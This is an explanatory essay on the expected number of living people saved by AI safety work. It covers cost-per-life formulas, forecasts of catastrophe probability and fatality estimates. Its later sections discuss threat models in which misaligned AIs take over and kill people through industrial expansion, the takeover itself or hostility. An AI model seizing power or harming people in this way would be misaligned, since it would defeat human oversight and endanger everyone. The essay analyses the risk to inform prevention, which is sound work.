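# Expected lives saved by reducing AI risk, counting only people alive today

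## What the calculation multiplies, and in what units

AI safety work is research, engineering and policy meant to make it less likely that advanced artificial intelligence causes a disaster. Some people who do or fund this work think such a disaster could kill billions of people, or everyone. Their best-known argument for spending on prevention is that if humanity dies out, future generations will never live, and there could have been an enormous number of people in them. A smaller body of writing considers only people alive today, and is about how many of them the work will save and the cost per life saved.

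The usual unit is expected lives saved. That means the number of deaths averted in each possible outcome, weighted by the outcome's probability and added up. A one-in-a-thousand chance of saving a million people comes to a thousand expected lives, although 999 times out of a thousand the money saves nobody. The price of one such life follows from a single division:

> cost per expected life saved = cost ÷ (people alive × probability of catastrophe × fatality fraction × relative risk reduction)

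Cost is the money spent, such as a grant, a salary or a year's budget. The number of people alive, about 8.3 billion, is uncontroversial. The probability of catastrophe is the chance, over a stated period, that AI causes an event that kills a large share of humanity. The fatality fraction is the share of living people who die if that event happens. Relative risk reduction is the share of the probability of catastrophe that the money removes.

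The probability and the fatality fraction have to describe the same event. When people in the field give estimates of "p(doom)", some mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilization or humanity's loss of control over society, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). A loss of control that leaves everyone alive has a fatality fraction of zero, however bad it is in other ways, so multiplying one person's probability of losing control by another person's death toll for extinction gives a meaningless result. Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* avoids this mismatch by counting only events that kill at least 5 billion people. The world has fewer than 9 billion people, so if everyone runs the same risk, each person's chance of dying in such an event is at least 5/9.

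### An invented example

Suppose 8.3 billion people are alive, and an AI catastrophe has a 5% probability and would kill half of them. Suppose also that $100 million of safety work cuts that probability by a thousandth, from 5% to 4.995%. Without the work, expected deaths are 8.3 billion × 0.05 × 0.5, or 207.5 million. The work reduces that number by a thousandth, saving 207,500 expected lives at about $480 each.

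No one could ever identify these people. The $100 million buys a 1-in-20,000 chance of averting an event that would kill 4.15 billion people, and otherwise it does not change the death toll.

In the table, one input changes at a time and the rest stay as they were.

| Change | Expected lives saved | Cost per expected life |
|---|---|---|
| None | 207,500 | $480 |
| Probability 10%, not 5% | 415,000 | $240 |
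| Probability 1% | 41,500 | $2,400 |
| Everyone dies, not half | 415,000 | $240 |
| One person in ten dies | 41,500 | $2,400 |
| Risk falls by 1% of itself, not 0.1% | 2,075,000 | $48 |
| Risk falls by 0.01% of itself | 20,750 | $4,800 |
| The same cut costs $1 billion | 207,500 | $4,800 |

Doubling any factor in the denominator halves the cost per life saved. A tenfold disagreement about the risk reduction therefore changes the result as much as a tenfold disagreement about the probability, and the inputs that matter most are the ones people know least about.

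Disagreements about the factors also multiply. Using the low row for each factor (1% probability, one in ten dead, a cut of 0.01%) gives 830 expected lives saved at about $120,000 each. Using the high rows gives 8.3 million lives at $12 each. These two results differ by a factor of 10,000, although each input alone changes the cost per life by a factor of ten or less from the starting case.

### Percent, percentage points and the microdoom

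"Reduces the risk by 0.1%" can mean a relative or an absolute reduction. The example uses a relative reduction, a thousandth of whatever the risk was. An absolute reduction of 0.1 percentage points, from 5% to 4.9%, would save 4.15 million expected lives at about $24 each, a twentieth of the $480 for the relative reduction. The two results always differ by a factor of one divided by the starting probability, so confusing them causes the largest error when the catastrophe is unlikely.

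Estimates express the reduction in risk in either relative or absolute terms. Lewis (2018), in *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction*, uses relative cuts, where a 1% reduction takes a 1% risk down to 0.99%. Shulman and Thornley use percentage points. An absolute figure already includes the probability of catastrophe, so the formula has no separate term for it. This makes the calculation shorter but harder to check. A reader who thinks catastrophe is ten times less likely than the author does cannot divide the result by ten without knowing whether the author's reduction depended on the author's probability. Sometimes it must, because a risk of 0.05% cannot be reduced by 0.1 percentage points.

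People who compare AI safety projects and careers use a small absolute unit called the microdoom, a one-in-a-million change in the probability of existential catastrophe, meaning one that destroys humanity's long-term potential. If the catastrophe would kill everyone, averting one microdoom saves about 8,300 people alive today in expectation. The risk reduction in the example is 50 microdooms, assuming its catastrophe qualifies as existential. At 8,300 lives each, that would be 415,000 lives, and multiplying by the fatality fraction of one half gives 207,500, as before.

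People with very different ideas about the size of the future can still compare projects in microdooms. But a microdoom is a change in total risk over all time. Two people may agree on how much a project lowers the risk over the next ten years and still disagree about how many microdooms that is, because one of them expects the danger to last for centuries afterwards.

### What the next dollar does

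The phrase "the risk reduction that a dollar buys" is also ambiguous, because it could refer to the average effect or the marginal effect. Suppose the whole field has spent $1 billion so far and has taken 10% off the risk. Its average effect is then 1% per $100 million, which is $48 a life in the table. But a donor buys the marginal effect, which is whatever the next $100 million adds to work that will go ahead anyway. If the best projects were funded first, the next $100 million might remove only 0.1%, which brings the cost back to $480 a life.

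How steeply returns drop is mostly guesswork. In a forum comment on the question behind *Prioritizing x risks may require caring about future people*, one writer guesses that the first billion dollars spent on reducing existential risk is very cost-effective and that later donations return perhaps 10 to 100 times less. Even a 10-fold drop would affect the result as much as any single change in the table. Dividing a field's achievements by its budget therefore shows whether the field was worth funding, but a donor deciding where to give needs an estimate of what additional money would achieve.

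### Lives or life-years

Counting lives gives an 85-year-old and a three-year-old the same weight, while counting life-years, where one unit is one year of life for one person, gives more weight to the child. Lewis converted lives to life-years by subtracting the mean age, 38, from worldwide life expectancy, 70.5. The average person would then lose 32.5 years if everyone died tomorrow, and the world's 7.6 billion people (the population in 2018) would lose 247 billion years in total. Lewis called this method naive. It gives a somewhat low figure because someone who has already reached 38 can expect to live past the life expectancy at birth, but it is good enough for a rough conversion. Applied to the invented example, it turns 207,500 lives into about 6.7 million life-years at roughly $15 each.

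Counting life-years rather than lives matters when comparing AI safety with work that saves a particular age group. A catastrophe that strikes at random kills people of all ages. Malaria kills mostly young children, who might have had 70 years ahead of them, about twice the average for all people alive today. As one reader of Lewis's post noticed, a comparison per life therefore overstates the relative value of preventing catastrophes by a factor of about two. Weighting the years for ill health has a smaller effect than one might expect. Lewis points out that it would change the result by a factor of two only if every survivor had to live with a burden comparable to major depression or blindness.

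### Why anyone would count only the living

Thornley's *A Fission Problem for Person-Affecting Views* opens with a choice between two donations of $4,500. One goes to a malaria charity and saves a child, who lives another 70 years. The other goes to an organization working on nuclear risk and raises the chance that humanity survives the century by one in ten quadrillion. If survival leads to a hundred quadrillion good lives, the nuclear donation adds ten lives in expectation, or 700 years of life, which is ten times as much as the malaria donation.

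If we count only people alive today, the nuclear donation saves an expected 0.0000008 of a life, even if failing to survive the century would mean death for all 8 billion of them. That is more than $5 billion per life, and the malaria donation does about a million times better. Thornley's probabilities are made up for illustration, but they show that a tiny reduction in risk can look hugely valuable when multiplied by the whole future and worthless when multiplied by the present population. When only the living count, the work has to reduce the risk by an amount large enough to notice, or at least to debate.

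Some people accept the restriction because they hold a person-affecting view, on which an outcome is better or worse only if it is better or worse for particular people. Saving a living person is good for that person. But on this view nobody has a duty to create a new happy person, because no one goes without if that person never exists. Greaves's *Population axiology* quotes the philosopher Jan Narveson's slogan that we are in favor of "making people happy, but neutral about making happy people". These views also have practical appeal because, as Thornley explains, they mostly avoid the conclusion that people today must ruin their own lives for a tiny improvement in the odds that a vast future population exists.

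Others count only the living for tactical reasons, though they think the restriction is philosophically wrong. Thornley, for example, argues against person-affecting views in the paper with the two donations, but in the chapter with Shulman aims to give governments a case for prevention that they can act on. Many voters do not believe that the absence of future generations would be an overwhelming moral loss. A government that did believe it would have to demand extreme sacrifices from its citizens for minute reductions in risk, which no democracy would tolerate for long. If the deaths of living people are enough to justify the spending, nobody has to settle the philosophy first. For readers who also care about future people, the result is a lower bound on the value of the work, provided the work does not make the long-run future worse.

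### People alive now and people alive then

The phrase "alive today" is imprecise because the catastrophe would happen in the future. If it happens in 2050, some of today's 8.3 billion people will already have died of other causes, and the catastrophe will kill many people who do not exist yet. Whether those people count depends on which person-affecting view one holds.

Presentism holds that only people who exist now matter, so the formula should count only the people alive today who will still be alive when the catastrophe strikes. That group shrinks over time, and its members age, so each has fewer years left to lose. The correction is modest for near dates. Shulman and Thornley calculate that 6.45% of Americans alive in 2025 will die of other causes within ten years, and that about 80% of the American life-years saved by averting a catastrophe in 2035 would go to people alive in 2025.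 If the catastrophe is a century away, almost no one alive today will still be living when it strikes. Lewis points out that, on this view, a given cut in one year's risk is worth less if the year is 2028 than if it is 2018, and that the whole calculation becomes very sensitive to how soon the danger comes.

Greaves finds few, if any, serious defenders of strict presentism, and gives an example that shows why it is hard to defend. Two futures have the same number of people, none of them born yet. In one they all live in bliss, and in the other they all live in hell. A strict presentist has to call the two futures equally good.

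As an alternative, Lewis considers counting everyone who will exist regardless of the choice at hand, a view philosophers call necessitarianism. On this view, a bomb with a thousand-year timer still does harm, and the formula uses the full population at the time of the catastrophe. But, as Shulman pointed out in a comment on Lewis's post, almost nobody in the future exists regardless. Small disturbances today change who meets whom and when, and so change the identity of every child not yet conceived. Taken literally, necessitarianism then gives nearly the same count as presentism. Getting the larger number requires counting population sizes rather than particular individuals, or treating the different people who would exist under different choices as stand-ins for each other. Some philosophers do this, though it gives up part of what made the view attractive.

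Most estimates multiply by today's population without further adjustment. For a presentist, this causes little error if the catastrophe is five or ten years away, but it increasingly overstates the value of safety work if the catastrophe comes later.

### Where the argument came from

This kind of multiplication was applied to a particle collider before it was applied to AI. Around 2000, physicists were debating whether a new collider at Brookhaven might produce "strangelets", a hypothetical form of matter that could convert the whole Earth into more of itself. One team put the probability below 2 in 100 million and called that safe. In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, Kent (2003) multiplied that bound by the 6 billion people then alive and got 120 expected deaths. This was only an upper limit, and on accepted theory the true risk was zero. Still, Kent argued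 that nobody would have authorized an experiment that was certain to kill 120 people, so the bound alone could not show that the collider was safe. The physicist who led the panel at CERN, the European laboratory, called the multiplication "absurd". Kent replied that people are normally averse to risk, which makes a small chance of killing everyone at least as bad as the certainty of killing the expected number. Kent counted future generations only afterwards, in a separate step that raised the stakes another ten-million-fold.

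The judge and legal scholar Richard Posner applied cost-benefit analysis to several such risks in his 2004 book *Catastrophe*. Parson (2007), in a review titled *The Big One*, explains how Posner valued the loss from an asteroid strike that kills everyone. He doubled the 6 billion deaths to allow for future lives and valued each at $50,000, for a total of $600 trillion. For a smaller asteroid that kills 1.5 billion people, he left out the doubling because humanity would survive, so that estimate counts only people alive at the time. He then divided yearly spending on prevention by the loss to find the probability at which the spending would make sense. In a talk about the book, covered in Reason's *What is Richard Posner So Afraid Of?*, the same method gave 1 in 500,000 a year for a plague that kills 100 million Americans, and Posner thought the real danger was much higher.

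Parson objected that this compares totals when it should compare margins. If no available measure can lower a risk, we should spend nothing on it, however terrible it is. In terms of the formula above, Posner had left out the last factor. He also briefly considered superintelligent machines but set them aside as a danger that would need decades of further science.

Matheny (2007), in *Reducing the Risk of Human Extinction*, estimated the cost-effectiveness of preventing asteroid impacts, with most of the value coming from future lives. In 2018, Lewis made an estimate for extinction from any cause, counting only living people, and got an average of $9,200 per life-year. Lewis knew of no earlier attempt, but readers soon pointed some out. One, made for AI the year before, assumed a 1-in-10 risk of AI killing everyone within 50 years and $1 billion of extra research that cuts this risk by a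 relative 1%. With 8 billion people, that comes to $125 per life. This estimate includes every factor of the formula, with the fatality fraction set at one.

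## The probability of catastrophe

The estimate of $125 per life assumed a 1-in-10 chance that AI kills everyone within 50 years. There are no past cases from which to calculate that chance. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of neural networks, puts the chance of doom at 10% to 20%, but he told CNN in August 2026 that anyone who offers such figures is "really just making a wild guess", Axios reported.

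People who do the calculation therefore tend to borrow the probability, often from a few sources from 2022 and 2023. The borrowed figures range from 0.38% to 25%, partly because the forecasters disagree and partly because they were answering different questions.

### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June through October 2022. Its 169 participants were 80 experts on risks such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics, and 89 superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, mostly on short-range political and economic questions. Over four stages, they made forecasts, argued about them in teams and revised them. The organizers gave prizes to participants who gave well-argued reasons for their forecasts.

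Forecasts about 2100 cannot be checked for decades, so for dates after 2030 the organizers used "reciprocal scoring", in which participants also predict each other's forecasts and score better the closer they get. People who are good at this may not be more accurate about 2100. Hadshar, writing with the institute, notes that superforecasters outscored experts because they were better at predicting the forecasts of other superforecasters, a small group who had discussed forecasts with each other at length.

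The AI question was about the chance that AI causes human extinction or leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive. These were the median answers:

| Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 88 superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| 29 AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that after months of argument, neither group had materially changed the other's views. According to *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*, 7 of 163 participants put the risk of extinction from AI at exactly zero, which implies that safety work can't save any lives by preventing extinction.

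Both medians are open to doubt. A reader of Hadshar's post, citing the tournament's full report, pointed out that 42% of the experts had attended meetups of effective altruism, a movement with a long-standing interest in AI risk, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The reader also noted that the general public's median answer fell from 5% to 1 in 15 million when the organizers asked the question differently. If the experts were even a fraction as suggestible, the earlier estimates they read during the tournament could have raised their answers, since several of those estimates were exactly 5%.

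The superforecasters' figure has a different weakness. It is low largely because they doubted that powerful AI would arrive in time. After the tournament, the organizers asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can cheaply replace human labor, exists by 2070. Among the 78 superforecasters who replied, the median risk of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%. The experts' median rose from 2% to 6%. So someone who shares the superforecasters' view of the danger but is confident that AGI will come well before 2070 would put the risk at about 1%.

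The superforecasters also underestimated how fast AI would progress. In July 2025 AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. Across four measures of AI progress, superforecasters gave the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. But over all 38 questions with known answers, the two groups were about equally accurate, and participants with better scores did not hold consistently higher or lower views of long-run risk, so the superforecasters' errors on AI seem only a weak reason to prefer the experts' 3%.

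### AI researchers and Samotsvety

Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, surveyed 2,778 researchers in autumn 2023 who had recently published at one of six leading AI venues. One question was about the probability that future AI advances cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Among the 1,321 people who answered it, the median estimate was 5% and the mean was 16.2%.

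Most people quote the median, but expected deaths are proportional to the probability of catastrophe, so someone who thinks each respondent is equally likely to be right should use the mean. Using the mean instead of the median triples the estimate of lives saved. The argument for the median is that a few respondents who answer 90% without much thought can raise the mean substantially.

The question also had no deadline, so a respondent who answered 5% could have been thinking of a disaster in 2030 or one in 2300, when nobody alive today would still be living.

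It is hard to know how much thought lies behind the answers. In the same survey, one group estimated when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and another group estimated when they would be able to do so for every occupation. The events are nearly the same, but the researchers' forecasts gave the first a 50% chance of happening by 2047 and the second a 50% chance by 2116. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), another survey, found that many AI experts are highly skilled in machine learning but have had little exposure to basic AI safety ideas. Grace and colleagues caution that expertise in AI research does not make their respondents experts in forecasting.

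Samotsvety is a small group of forecasters, most of whom had strong records on public prediction platforms. In September 2022, the group estimated a 25% chance of misaligned AI takeover by 2100, provided no other catastrophe comes first (Samotsvety, 2022). Eleven members gave answers ranging from 3% to 91.5%. The group dropped the highest and lowest answers and took the geometric mean of the remaining odds. Five of the eleven had not been heavily involved in effective altruism before joining, and their combined estimate was 14%.

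This 25% is about 66 times the superforecasters' 0.38%, although some members of Samotsvety are superforecasters too. Part of the gap arises because the two forecasts are of different events. A takeover in which AI systems seize all power but nobody dies counts towards the 25% but not towards the 0.38%.

### What has moved since

Much of the material from 2025 and 2026 cannot be used directly in the formula. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favor slowing or stopping frontier development, but this opinion about policy doesn't provide a probability of catastrophe. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that, before a Harvard event on AI risk, the audience put the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment at 50.5% on average.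 But that audience was self-selected, and the benchmark for comparison was still the 2023 survey of researchers.

In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, gave a greater than 10% chance that AI "could kill all humans" within a decade, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Researcher Believes More Than 10% Chance AI 'Could Kill All Humans'* (2026), which relays a BBC report. The tournament's AI experts had given a median estimate of 1.1% for extinction by 2050. Hubinger's figure is at least nine times as high, for a period ending 14 years earlier, but one person's estimate is weak evidence about experts in general. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano also now sees "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term", as quoted by Chivers (2026) in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*.

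Estimates of the total probability seem to have changed less than the forecast dates. Axios lists about 20% for Elon Musk and 10% to 25% for Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, close to what Samotsvety forecast in 2022. One of Samotsvety's members wrote in May 2026 that the group's current figure would probably still be around 25%. The extremes are still far apart. Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety scientist, has put the probability at 99.99%, while the AI researcher Yann LeCun thinks an AI catastrophe is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust.

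### Extinction, takeover and "doom"

The most common misuse of these numbers is to pair a probability of takeover, or of "existential catastrophe", with the death toll of extinction. The events behind the main figures are quite different:

| Source | Event | Deadline | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tournament superforecasters | Extinction, or fewer than 5,000 people left | 2100 | 0.38% |
| Tournament AI experts | Extinction, or fewer than 5,000 people left | 2100 | 3% |
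| Grace and colleagues | Extinction or similarly severe disempowerment | None | 5% |
| Samotsvety | Misaligned AI takeover | 2100 | 25% |
| Hubinger | AI kills all humans | About 2036 | Over 10% |

Only the extinction forecasts imply a fatality fraction of one. Calculating expected deaths from the figures by Grace and colleagues and by Samotsvety also requires an estimate of how many people would die if the forecast event happened.

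In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Freitas-Groff estimates the risks of both extinction and takeover by looking at past cases that the arrival of superhuman AI might resemble, such as large animals dying out after humans arrived, dangerous inventions, and product recalls. Depending on how one combines the cases, the average chance of human extinction by 2070 is between about 0.03% and 4%, and the average share of humanity's resources that AI would come to control is 16% to 26%. Freitas-Groff calls this a rough exercise with many judgment calls, and the extinction range is wide, but the share of resources is well above the chance of extinction on any of the averages.

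Hadshar's table lists an estimate of about 14% by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith beside the tournament's forecasts of AI killing a tenth of humanity, so readers could mistake them for estimates of the same outcome. A footnote explains that Carlsmith's figure is for AI systems seeking power in ways that do great damage, say more than $1 trillion worth, which could happen without any deaths.

The error can also make the risk look too small. An extinction forecast leaves out catastrophes that kill billions of people but not everyone, so using it alone underestimates expected deaths.

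### A year or a century

Another mistake is to confuse the risk in one year with the risk over a century. If the danger is the same every year, the conversion used in *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions* is

> annual risk = 1 − (1 − total risk)^(1 ÷ number of years)

Over the 78 years from the start of 2023 to the end of 2100, the superforecasters' 0.38% is equivalent to about 0.005% a year, or 1 in 20,000, and Samotsvety's 25% to about 0.37% a year. Mistaking the superforecasters' 0.38% for an annual figure would imply a risk of about 26% by 2100, slightly above Samotsvety's.

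The formula is also accurate only if the risk is constant. At a constant rate, the superforecasters' 0.38% would imply 0.14% by 2050, but they forecast 0.03%. They expected most of the danger in the second half of the century. The AI experts' 3% would imply 1.1% by 2050, which matches their forecast.

An annual rate may be the wrong way to describe the risk from AI. It suits asteroids because one could hit in any year, and surviving 2030 does not make 2031 safer. The arrival of superhuman AI might be more like a single trial, with the risk concentrated in a few years. Freitas-Groff therefore estimates the risk per invention, per ten years and per fifty years separately.

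### Forecasts that already include safety work

When forecasters estimate the probability of catastrophe, they usually account for what they expect people to do to prevent it. Tournament participants who gave low numbers argued that AI safety is a growing field, that governments will regulate AI if it becomes dangerous, and that people will not hand AI control of critical systems. Their 0.38% is the risk they expect to remain despite these precautions.

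Suppose the AI experts likewise expected safety work to halve the risk when they estimated it at 3%. Without that work, the risk would be 6%. The whole field would then reduce the risk by 3 percentage points, saving 249 million expected lives if a catastrophe would kill all 8.3 billion people. Halving the 3% again would give a reduction of only 1.5 points, or 124.5 million lives, which undervalues the field by half.

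A donor adding money to work that will go ahead anyway should start from 3%, and using 6% would double the result. Forecasts that assume little will change can also overstate the risk for this calculation. In a survey by MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland, reported by Axios, experts gave a 21.5% chance of catastrophic harm from dangerous AI capabilities between 2025 and 2030, "under the current business path". If companies or governments change course, as many people are trying to make them do, the donor should start from a lower figure. The harm in question is also much broader than extinction. The Harvard event's question added the qualifier "unimpeded", which the organizers list as one possible reason their audience's answers were so high.

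### A borrowed number that nobody had published

In April 2026 Hazem, a first-year student at the University of Pennsylvania, published a calculator for the value of an AI safety career. Its default probability of AI catastrophe was 0.75%, which Hazem described as roughly what Samotsvety would estimate. *What is the Expected Value of Working on AI Safety?* (Hazem, 2026) concluded that one new researcher does as much good as donating about $5.1 million a year to the charities recommended by GiveWell, which looks for cheap ways to save lives.

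On May 18 a member of Samotsvety pointed out in the comments that the group's published figure was 25%, and that 0.75% was lower than even its most optimistic member's estimate. The post also cited a January 2026 Samotsvety forecast of AGI that did not exist; the real one was three years older. Hazem had used the AI model Claude to find sources, could not say where the 0.75% had come from, and had probably not double-checked it. Hazem added a correction at the top, warned that other numbers might also be wrong, and left the rest of the article unchanged.

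Raising the probability of catastrophe from 0.75% to 25% multiplies any estimate proportional to it by about 33. Hazem's $5.1 million a year becomes about $170 million. In the previous section's invented example, where $100 million removes a thousandth of the risk and a catastrophe kills half of humanity, the cost per life saved drops from about $3,200 to $96. Hazem says GiveWell's top charities save a life for $3,000 to $5,500. The safety work in that example is therefore roughly as cost-effective as the charities at 0.75% and more than 30 times as cost-effective at 25%.

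The corrected figure of 25% still needs an adjustment before it goes into the calculator, because it is the chance of a takeover and the calculator assumes a catastrophe kills everyone. If half of humanity would survive a takeover, the right multiplier is about 17. An extinction probability of 0.75% is not absurd, since it lies between the estimates of the tournament's superforecasters and its experts. Hazem now endorses the post only as a demonstration of what skeptical assumptions imply, which is a fair use of it.

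### When it happens

A probability of catastrophe "by 2100" does not indicate when in the century it would happen, and a later catastrophe could kill fewer of the people alive today because more of them would already have died.

The superforecasters' 0.38% gives three different totals depending on which people are counted. *How much is reducing catastrophic and extinction risk worth, assuming XPT forecasts?* uses the projected population in 2100 and gets 39.3 million expected deaths, many of them among people not yet born. Using today's population instead gives 31.5 million. Some of those people will die of other causes before a catastrophe could kill them, and excluding them requires splitting the forecast by date. As a rough guess for the middle of each period, 90% of people alive today would still be alive when a catastrophe before 2050 struck, and 45% when a later one did. The 0.03% risk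 before 2050 then contributes 2.2 million expected deaths and the 0.35% risk after it 13.1 million, for a total of about 15 million.

The same correction lowers the AI experts' figure from 249 million expected deaths to about 153 million. This cut is proportionally smaller because they expected more of the danger before 2050, so the gap between the two groups grows from eightfold to tenfold. Hubinger's forecast needs hardly any correction, since the great majority of people alive today will still be alive in ten years.

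## How many living people an AI catastrophe would kill

Most published calculations, including the $125 estimate and Hazem's calculator, assume that the catastrophe would kill everyone. When the forecast is of an AI takeover, that assumption is a guess, and the people who make it often don't say so.

The alternative is to list the possible outcomes, give each one its own probability and fatality fraction, and add up the results:

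> expected deaths = people alive × [(probability of outcome 1 × fatality fraction 1) + (probability of outcome 2 × fatality fraction 2) + …]

The outcomes must not overlap, or the sum includes some deaths twice. In this invented example, 8.3 billion people are alive and there is a 10% chance that something goes badly wrong.

| Outcome | Probability | Fatality fraction | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
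| Extinction | 0.5% | 100% | 41.5 million |
| Catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity | 5% | 10% | 41.5 million |
| AI takeover that kills nobody | 4.5% | 0% | 0 |
| None of these | 90% | 0% | 0 |

The total is 83 million expected deaths. Treating the same 10% as the probability that everyone dies would give 830 million. The smaller catastrophe is ten times as likely as extinction and kills a tenth as many people, so each accounts for half of the total. Halving the probability of either one would therefore save about 20.8 million expected lives.

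The two risks are no longer equal if we count future generations. Suppose a trillion more people will live if humanity survives, and that humanity would recover fully from losing a tenth of its population. Extinction then accounts for about 5 billion expected lives lost, and the smaller catastrophe still accounts for 41.5 million, less than a hundredth as many. The gap grows with the number of future people. People who care mainly about future generations can therefore concentrate on extinction and any other disaster from which humanity might never recover. People who count only the living also need forecasts for intermediate death tolls, and fewer of those forecasts exist.

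### Three ways a takeover could kill

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, guesses in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025) that an AI takeover, in which misaligned AIs seize effectively all power, would kill about half of the people now alive. This includes anyone changed against their will so thoroughly that it amounts to killing them. Greenblatt warns that the notes are low-effort and the topic very speculative.

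The first cause of death is industrial expansion. AIs in full control might build factories and power plants so fast that they boil the oceans or strip the biosphere for material, which would kill everyone unless the AIs protected people. Greenblatt thinks even a very small motive to do so would probably be enough, because protecting people would take so few resources. There is perhaps an 85% chance that AIs have such a motive and a 20% chance that it fails to save people anyway, so the chance that it exists and works is about 70%. After small adjustments for the possibilities that the AIs care much more than the minimum or don't want to expand quickly, Greenblatt arrives at a 25% chance that expansion kills a high fraction of humanity, including a 15% chance of extinction. The expected share of people killed is about 30%, of which 15 percentage points come from extinction, 7 from other cases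 of mass death and 7 from cases where a smaller fraction dies.

The second cause is the takeover itself. Killing people could help an AI seize or keep power, particularly if it is only slightly stronger than its opponents. But the AI might need human allies for a while, and mass killing too early could provoke a response it can't survive. Greenblatt was partly persuaded by the observation that human coups usually kill a small share of the population. Several readers objected that coup leaders want a population to rule, which an AI doesn't need. Greenblatt guesses that, if industrial expansion doesn't cause extinction, the takeover kills 25% of people in expectation, with a 5% chance of killing everyone.

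The third cause is AIs actively wanting to kill people or do something equivalent to killing them. AIs might acquire strange preferences about humans because humans feature so heavily in their training. Greenblatt considers this unlikely and gives it an 8% chance of causing many deaths, including a 4% chance of causing extinction.

Putting the three together, Greenblatt arrives at about a 25% chance of extinction, and about 35% of people dying in the other 75% of cases. That makes 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35 = 0.51, or half of humanity. The notes don't show where the 35% comes from, but one can get very close to it by treating the three causes as independent:

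| Cause | Chance of extinction | Average share killed if no extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 15% | 14 ÷ 85 = 16% |
| The takeover itself | 5% | 20 ÷ 95 = 21% |
| Active wish to kill | 4% | About 3% |
| All three together | 22% | 36% |

The last 3% is based on the assumption that about 70% of people die in a mass death short of extinction, the share that Greenblatt's numbers imply for industrial expansion. With 22% and 36%, the total is again 50%, so the estimate is at least consistent with its parts.

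The component estimates are less stable. In a later comment, Greenblatt raised his estimate of the chance that industrial expansion kills more than half of humanity to maybe 35%, and of the chance of something like extinction to maybe 25%. If the 25% also refers to industrial expansion, the same calculation gives a total of about 57%.

### Whether a tiny motive is enough

Half of humanity survives in this estimate mainly because of the 85% chance that AIs have some small motive to spare people. Christiano made the same argument earlier, in a reply to Nate Soares's essay *But why would the AI kill us?* Letting people live might delay the AIs' expansion by about a month, and they would lose between a billionth and a trillionth of the resources they could eventually reach in the universe. A trillionth of humanity's own resources is about $100 a year, and people spend far more than that on protecting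 nature and on honoring gods they don't believe in. Christiano suspects that most minds have messy preferences like ours, and that it would be strange to be confident that an AI cares nothing about the civilization that made it.

The AIs might also keep humans alive because they expect to meet alien civilizations, some of which might reward them for it. More speculatively, they might trade with civilizations they never meet but can reason about, with each side doing what the other would want because it expects the other to do the same. Asked how much of the hope rests on each motive, Greenblatt guessed 60% on trade of some kind and 40% on the AIs' own preferences. A reader who finds trade with aliens far-fetched therefore has reason to be much less optimistic than Greenblatt that people would survive industrial expansion.

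One objection is that a billionth of the universe is still an enormous amount. Another reader of Greenblatt's notes pointed out that a shopper who much prefers peaches to apples buys only peaches, rather than spending a small share of the budget on apples. In the same way, an AI that likes humans slightly may like an extra galaxy more. Greenblatt replied that a "small motive" means being willing to give up a billionth of one's resources, however much that turns out to be. He added that humans have such motives, since hardly anyone would wipe out an inhabited planet to gain a galaxy. The reader answered that this insensitivity to scale is a human quirk that a more capable mind would probably lack. Nobody can settle this yet, because it depends on the psychology of systems that don't exist.

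An AI that cares a little about humans may also care a little about thousands of other things, and pursuing some of them, such as making the Earth beautiful or restoring its ecosystems, would be fatal to humans.

A commenter on Redwood Research's blog accepted the structure of the argument but could put the chance that AIs care even slightly about people no higher than 10% to 15%. The commenter gave only about a 1% chance that AIs would care because of preferences acquired in training, because developers who managed to instill real concern for people would probably have prevented the takeover. Replacing Greenblatt's 85% with 15% leaves a 12% chance that AIs have a motive to spare people and that the motive is enough. Industrial expansion alone would then kill most or all of humanity in close to nine takeovers out of ten.

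Competition between AIs seems to be the hardest objection to answer, and it applies even if the AIs do care. A month's delay would matter little to AIs that already control everything, but in a war between AIs, a few days could decide who wins. Christiano thinks such a war is the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover. Greenblatt includes industrial races between AIs in the 20% chance that a small motive fails, so anyone who expects several rival AIs and little cooperation should raise that number.

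### The case that everyone dies

Soares's essay is about an AI that is completely indifferent to people. Such an AI would have no reason to leave them the sun. If it enclosed the sun to collect its energy, the Earth would freeze and everyone would die, even if nobody intended harm. The AI would also have a reason to kill people early, because a civilization that has just built one superintelligence could build a second, which might be a rival. Soares thinks killing everyone would be easier than guarding against that forever. Some horses survived the invention of the car because some people like horses, but Soares thinks getting an AI to like people in the right way is almost as hard as the entire problem of aligning it.

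A point that one of Greenblatt's readers made about weaker AIs strengthens the argument. Missiles, sabotage or competing AIs could still threaten an AI only a little smarter than humanity, so releasing a lethal virus would make the rest of its plan much simpler. A far stronger AI would have nothing to fear from people, but it could also take the planet apart. Most people survive only if the AI is too strong to need to kill them and also cares enough to avoid killing them by accident. On this view, Greenblatt's 50% looks high for the share who survive.

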